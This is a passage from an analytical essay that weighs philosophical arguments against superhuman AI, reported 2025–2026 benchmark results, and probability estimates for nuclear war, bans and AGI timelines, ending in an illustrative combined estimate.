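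Today's AI systems also do mathematics very differently from the machine Lucas imagined, which printed only correct theorems. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) notes that people rely on intuition and analogy to find proofs, and suggests that language models can provide useful shortcuts despite their errors. A model can guess freely if another program checks the result. Human mathematicians also guess, make mistakes and ask others to check their work.

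### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different secular argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They believe that the mind is physical but that nobody can model it well enough to reproduce human intelligence in a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith begin with the difference between simple and complex systems. Physicists can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because a few unchanging laws govern the planets' movements. But a brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its parts change as it works, so its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers can't write equations that predict such a system accurately, and that machine learning can't find them either, because it needs representative data. They accept that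 AI can be very useful for narrower tasks with more regular data.

They are right that nobody can predict a person's behaviour exactly, and probably nobody ever will. But building a machine that does better than people doesn't require that. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without a model of his brain, because it needed to find good moves, not the moves Lee would have played. Chalmers made the same point about superhuman AI in general. He argued that machine learning and artificial evolution can lead to intelligence by a very different route from the human one, so their users don't need a complete theory of the human mind.

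Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Go has fixed rules, whereas businesses, governments and conversations are themselves complex systems, so a machine would have to act in a world it couldn't model. This is a better objection, but people can't model that world accurately either. A good finance minister doesn't have to predict every price, only to make better decisions than the alternatives. Superhuman AI would likewise only have to perform better than people.

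Machines can also learn useful things about complex systems from imperfect data. The weather is chaotic, and forecasts become unreliable after a week or two. Yet in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather records, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Human society is harder to predict, because people invent new things and react to forecasts, but GraphCast is evidence that a system's complexity doesn't stop machines from outperforming the best existing methods.

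Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human conversation. Language models have made that claim much harder to defend, because they can discuss almost any subject with strangers who say things nobody has said before. The models still make mistakes that few people would make, especially in long conversations.

### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

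Many philosophers reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Even if Searle was right, his example is no obstacle to superhuman AI, because it assumes that the answers are excellent. So Chalmers set Searle's objection aside when he defined intelligence by behaviour.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has similar doubts about machine consciousness, and argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but a brain's activity can't easily be separated from its cells, which constantly work to keep themselves alive. A simulation of a brain might therefore lack experience, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

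Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and thinks people expect them to go together partly because they do in humans. He thinks AI could become far more intelligent without becoming conscious. His doubts about AI consciousness matter a great deal for deciding how to treat AI systems, but they are not a reason to expect those systems to fail at intellectual work.

Someone could still argue that good work requires feeling. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he wouldn't accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an examiner who questions the machine about its sonnet and gets thoughtful answers about rhythm and word choice. He doubted that Jefferson would call such a machine "an easy contrivance". Jefferson's test concerns why the machine wrote the poem, so a machine could fail the test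 and still write a poem that a reader who didn't know the author would prefer to poems by people.

Feeling may be essential to some work. A grieving person may want comfort only from somebody who has also lost a parent, and a machine could at best pretend to have had that experience. But few intellectual jobs are like this. Patients might prefer a human doctor for the same reason, but still accept a machine's diagnosis if the machine was right more often.

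If consciousness does help people reason, for example by combining information from different parts of the brain, a machine might do the same job without consciousness, or it might become conscious by doing it. Superhuman AI could arrive in either case.

### What machines could do by late 2026

Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. He thought they drew these conclusions from the machines they had seen, which were mostly ugly and designed for one narrow purpose. Newer machines can test such claims, and the results of 2025 and 2026 refute several recent ones.

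The clearest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and its hardest tier is meant to resemble research. When Epoch released that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

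Unlike test problems, research problems don't have known answers. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to decide how many of the manuscripts are important, but a correctly proved theorem can be new even if it is minor.

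ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

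The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The lower score came from a standard harness used the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score also counts when deciding whether any machine can do the task, because a model and its harness are both parts of a machine. The foundation did not claim that Astra had reached general human-level intelligence.

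Models can also complete much longer software tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023. By May its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR said that its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably. A model that succeeds half the time is much less reliable than most employers would want.

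The results are much weaker in open-ended research, where nobody supplies a clear goal or an automatic check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra.

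OpenAI's own figures also suggest that people are still necessary. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

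In natural science, it can be hard to tell how much a model contributed. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have done useful work, but the case is poor evidence that it can make discoveries on its own.

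### What the results refute

These results show that machines can solve some research-level mathematical problems and keep track of some tasks that take longer than a few minutes. They also make it very hard to argue that machines can only repeat what they have seen. Anyone who thought a soul was necessary for these abilities has to accept either that some machines have souls or that the abilities don't require one.

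A defender of the soul could argue that the models only recombine the work of people who had souls. Even if so, that work already exists, and developers can keep using it. The argument would save the third premise only if recombining human work could never surpass the best human work. AI systems can also learn from their own attempts. In 2017, a version of AlphaGo became stronger than all earlier versions without studying any human games.

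The results don't refute Searle, Seth or Pope Leo, because none of them bases his view on a test that machines have passed. A model could prove a thousand theorems without experiencing anything. The results don't refute Lucas's argument either, since he expected machines to beat people at most arithmetic.

The results also don't prove that machines will succeed at everything people can do. AI systems are weak at choosing good questions, noticing that a result matters and knowing when to abandon an idea. A defender of the soul can point to these weaknesses, but a more ordinary explanation is that these skills are hard to train. A computer can't check the answers as it can in mathematics, and the value of a research question may take years to become clear.

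If machines struggle with open-ended research mainly because it is hard to train them for it, they should improve as developers find better ways to judge the research. If such research requires a soul, machines should remain poor at it however much effort people put in. A few years of weak results would not be enough to support the soul explanation, since a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March was a poor guide to what machines would be able to do by September.

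## How likely each obstacle is to arise in time

The chance that a nuclear war or a ban comes before superhuman AI depends on how many years away superhuman AI is. For war, the hazard rate is the probability that one starts in a given year if none has started before. If this rate is *p* every year, the chance of no war in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

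| Yearly chance of war | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.25% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 40% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |

The Harvard nuclear policy researcher Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over the long term. The chance is about 5% over 50 years but only 0.5% over five, so someone who expects superhuman AI soon can't expect a nuclear war to prevent it.

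Most nuclear wars would only delay AI, so the chance that war prevents superhuman AI is lower than the chance of war. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to about 18% over the next 20 years. If 2% of nuclear wars would end AI development permanently, which seems high given how likely survivors are to rebuild, the chance that a war in that period prevents superhuman AI is about 0.4%.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

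*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on the subject. In it, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table compares their median answers with earlier surveys collected in the paper, and with a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced*.

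| Event | Forecasters | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people before 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same | Sample of the US public, 2024 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts, 2022 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Russia and the US attack each other with nuclear weapons by 2035, if New START lapses | 24 Metaculus users, 2024 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
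| Someone uses nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% |
| A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |

Much of the spread in these forecasts comes from how they define nuclear war. A single bomb would have met the definition in the 2005 question, but it would barely affect AI. A war between India and Pakistan could kill ten million people and still delay AI by only a few years. The most relevant forecasts are for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, because a war on that scale could stop AI development for decades.

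The superforecasters gave almost the same yearly chance of 10 million deaths as of 800 million. Different people answered the two questions, but the similarity still suggests the numbers are rough. Nobody can check them against a record of past nuclear wars. No nuclear attack followed the 2005 forecast, but that was the likely result even if the true chance was 20%.

The risk of nuclear war also changes from year to year. Bunn notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at one in three. In 2022, American agencies thought there was a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That year, a group of experienced Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.35% chance that the United States and Russia would each launch at least 100 warheads at the other, according to *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting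 nuclear risk in 2022*.

The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study also saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but saw only a 5% chance of such fighting.

Some estimates are much higher. In April 2026, the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and said the world could expect about 35 years before a nuclear catastrophe, according to Correio do Estado's *Ele venceu o Prêmio Nobel de Física e agora fez alerta severo*. At that rate, the chance of a war passes 50% after about 35 years. Gross called his estimate a personal assessment rather than a scientific prediction.

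Surveys that count how many people expect a war don't measure how likely those people think it is. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years. If they all thought a war was 51% likely and the other respondents thought it was 5% likely, the average estimate would be 23%. The 447 respondents also chose to take part, and 78.5% of them expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in that time, according to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*.

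The same caution applies to a United Nations survey in which 76% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within seven years. The UN said in its report that the rankings measured perceptions of risk, according to *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

### When superhuman AI might arrive

Forecasts of superhuman AI differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, some of the scenario's forecasters now have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s but still see a substantial chance that it arrives before 2030.

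The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to the definition of superhuman AI used here.

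Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The 20% chance they give to no AGI this century has to cover war, bans, technical failure and every other obstacle. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress, which is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than 2050.

Nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, so it is better to compare the yearly chances of war and superhuman AI than to pick a date. If war has a yearly chance *p* and superhuman AI has a yearly chance *a*, the chance that war comes first is about *p* ÷ (*p* + *a*). A median wait of six years for superhuman AI means that *a* is about 11%, and a median wait of 24 years means about 2.9%. If *p* is the experts' 0.25%, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe comes first is about 2% with the six-year wait and 8% with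 the 24-year wait.

A conventional war is much more likely to come first. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from the prediction site Manifold of 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thought the first figure was a bit high. The author also complained that AI forecasts usually leave out wars unrelated to AI. Including a 37% chance of an invasion that would delay AI by three years would make the average forecast about a year later.

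### An estimate of less than 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) allowed for war and regulation and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

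| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power stations | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Early AGI doesn't delay further progress | 90% | 95% |
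| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All of them together | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the figure for war on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline. Most of the war risk came from Taiwan. A group of superforecasters had estimated a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers at only 10%. Their 70% for regulation was a guess. They thought governments would probably act as people began to fear for their jobs, but that AI's benefits would most likely keep anyone from stalling its development.

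War and regulation each multiply the estimate by 0.7, so together they cut it roughly in half. Without them it would still be only 0.8%. The estimate is low mainly because of the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to about 1.1%. By 2100 war and regulation matter much less, because most wars would only delay AGI and there would have been time to recover.

A critic could accept every number in the table and still reject the multiplication. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a modest probability. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who had survived five stages would have been much stronger than Silver had assumed,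 so the chance of surviving the sixth should have been above 50%.

Progress on one step towards AGI can also make up for a lack of progress on another. For example, better methods can make up for missing chips. Suppose five independent influences on a project are each equally likely to help or hinder it by about the same amount. The chance that all five help is 1 in 32, but the chance that they help overall is 1 in 2. Critics of the estimate argued that a war or a shortage of chips would likewise make AGI harder to build, but not impossible.

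Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated much of this, and cited Silver's mistake themselves. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed that if AGI was in sight, companies would build chip factories much faster, and war and regulation would become more likely. They also noted that the same method gives 41% by 2100, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

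The reply is convincing about Silver's mistake but less so about the trade-offs between steps. An estimate of 41% by 2100 shows that multiplying probabilities can give a large number when most of the steps are close to certain, but not that AGI needs every step. Superhuman AI as defined here doesn't need them all, since it requires no robots and could cost more than $25 an hour.

Several of the technical steps also look much easier than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to between 100,000 and a million H100 chips. They allowed that AGI might need up to 10,000 times more or less computing power. Capable models now run on a small rack of processors, near the bottom of that range, but this is evidence only about the tasks those models can already do.

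Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also worried that AI would have to learn many skills slowly, through trial and error in the real world. Models have since learned a great deal of mathematics and programming by making huge numbers of attempts in parallel. Money has also been less of a problem than they expected. They thought a single company might find it extremely difficult to raise $100 billion for a speculative project, but the four largest American spenders promised an average of more than $160 billion each for 2026.

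As the technology becomes easier, more of the remaining doubt comes from politics. For example, if we leave out robots and raise the other technical steps to 85% for algorithms, 80% for learning, 60% for cost and 85% for chips and power, their combined probability is 35%. The five original figures for derailment reduce that to 13%. Without the risks of war and regulation, it would be 27%.

But if superhuman AI is close, there is less time for a war to derail it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower their derailment figures substantially. A 40% chance of severe war over 19 years is about 2.7% a year, or 13% over five years. If three-quarters of those wars delayed AGI past the deadline, the chance that war would not derail it would be about 91% over five years, instead of 70% over 19.

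### The chance of a ban

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of derailment by regulation at 30%. That figure includes national laws that would delay AI past 2043 without banning it in other countries, so it isn't a forecast of a treaty.

Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how likely all nuclear-armed states were to join a secure network for crisis communication if they had to decide within about three years. The median expert said 15% and the median superforecaster 10%. The experts' median rose only to 25% on the assumption that someone spent $500 million promoting the idea. Joining such a network is a very small concession for governments compared with giving up superhuman AI, so a ban in the next few years must be less likely than the network.

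A ban is more likely over a longer period, because governments would have more opportunities to change their minds. To illustrate, if the United States and China had a 1% chance each year of agreeing on an effective ban, the chance of a ban would be 5% within five years and 14% within 15. The actual yearly chance would probably stay close to zero in most years and jump after a serious accident.

### Credences for the soul argument

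The soul argument has no hazard rate, because its premises are already either true or false. People can instead assign each premise a credence, meaning how confident they are that it is true. For each premise after the first, they have to assume that the earlier premises are true.

The following credences are illustrative. The first premise, that sentience or thought requires a non-physical soul, gets 15%, somewhat below the share of philosophers who favour dualism about consciousness. The second, that machines won't have souls, gets 75%, the most Cutter's figures would allow. The third, that superhuman AI requires what only a soul can provide, gets 2%. The product is 0.15 × 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.2%.

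Someone who was certain that thought requires a soul but kept the same figures for the other two premises would put the argument at 1.5%. If they were also certain that no machine would ever have a soul, they would put it at 2%, the credence in the third premise, so belief in souls can't make the argument strong by itself.

The objection to multiplying many steps applies here too. Someone who believes that souls do our reasoning is more likely to accept the third premise than someone who thinks that souls only feel, so 2% may be too low for the first person. But if that credence were 10% and the other two stayed the same, the product would still be only 1.1%.

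### How the obstacles affect one another

War and bans affect each other, and progress in AI affects both, so we can't find the chance of escaping all three obstacles by multiplying the chances of escaping each one.

A race to build superhuman AI could cause a war. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) describes two ways this could happen as AI speeds up military research. In the first, no peaceful arrangement suits everyone. A country about to overtake all its rivals might promise not to dominate them, but the rivals couldn't hold it to that promise, so they might attack while they still could. In the second, a good arrangement exists, but leaders misunderstand the new technology or don't have time to agree.

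Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at any details, one might think rapid AI progress was equally likely to cut the risk of war tenfold or raise it tenfold. Those possibilities don't cancel out, because if the yearly risk is 0.25% now, it would become either 0.025% or 2.5%, which average about 1.3%, or five times the current risk.

Bunn lists fear that a rival is gaining dangerous capabilities among the reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first. AI that is not yet superhuman could also make war more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

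A war that began because of AI would probably start when superhuman AI was already close, which might be too late for the war to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt expects the surviving powers to be more hostile, more eager to rush towards powerful AI and less willing to consider a pause.

Fighting between the United States and China would probably end a ban, but narrowly avoiding war might help one. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

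A ban could also make war more or less likely. It would remove the main reason to attack a rival's AI projects, but members might have to use force against a country that broke the rules. Cotton-Barratt thinks that a lasting slowdown would reduce the danger of war, but that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some countries kept working in secret. A ban would also leave more time for wars unrelated to AI to break out before superhuman AI arrived.

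### A combined example

A combined estimate therefore has to treat worlds with and without a ban separately. Suppose developers would build superhuman AI in 15 years if nothing stopped them. This is later than many AI Futures forecasters expect but earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects. The 15-year figure and all the other inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value |
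|---|---|
| The soul argument is correct | 0.2% |
| The United States and China agree on an effective ban in time | 15% |
| The ban lasts permanently | 5% |
| How long it lasts otherwise | 30 years |
| Yearly chance of a large nuclear war without a ban | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a large nuclear war with a ban | 0.25% |
| Such a war ends AI development permanently | 2% |

Without a ban, the chance of a large nuclear war within 15 years is 7.2%. Multiplying this by the 2% chance that such a war would prevent superhuman AI gives 0.14%. Since the chance of no ban is 85%, war adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total.

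A ban has a 5% chance of being permanent. If it isn't, superhuman AI arrives after 45 years instead of 15, and the chance of a large nuclear war in that time is about 11%, even at the lower yearly rate. One such war in fifty ends AI development, which adds another 0.2 percentage points. The chance of prevention in a world with a ban is therefore about 5.2%. Since a ban has a 15% chance of happening, this adds about 0.78 percentage points to the overall chance of prevention.

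Adding 0.2 percentage points for the soul gives a total of about 1.1%. A long delay is much more likely. Every ban in this example lasts at least 30 years. If half of the wars also delayed AI by at least a decade, the chance of a delay that long would be about 18%.

The most influential number is the chance that a ban lasts permanently, because it accounts for most of the total and could be wrong by a large factor. Doubling the yearly chance of war in both worlds would raise the total only from 1.1% to about 1.3%. Changing how likely the ban is to last has a much larger effect:

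| Chance that the ban lasts permanently | Chance that superhuman AI never arrives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.8% |

Even if the ban were certain to last, the total would be only about 15%, because in this example the governments probably never agree to one. The total would pass 50% only if the governments were likely to agree to a ban and the ban was likely to last. If the chance of agreement were 70%, the ban would need a chance of just over 70% of lasting permanently.
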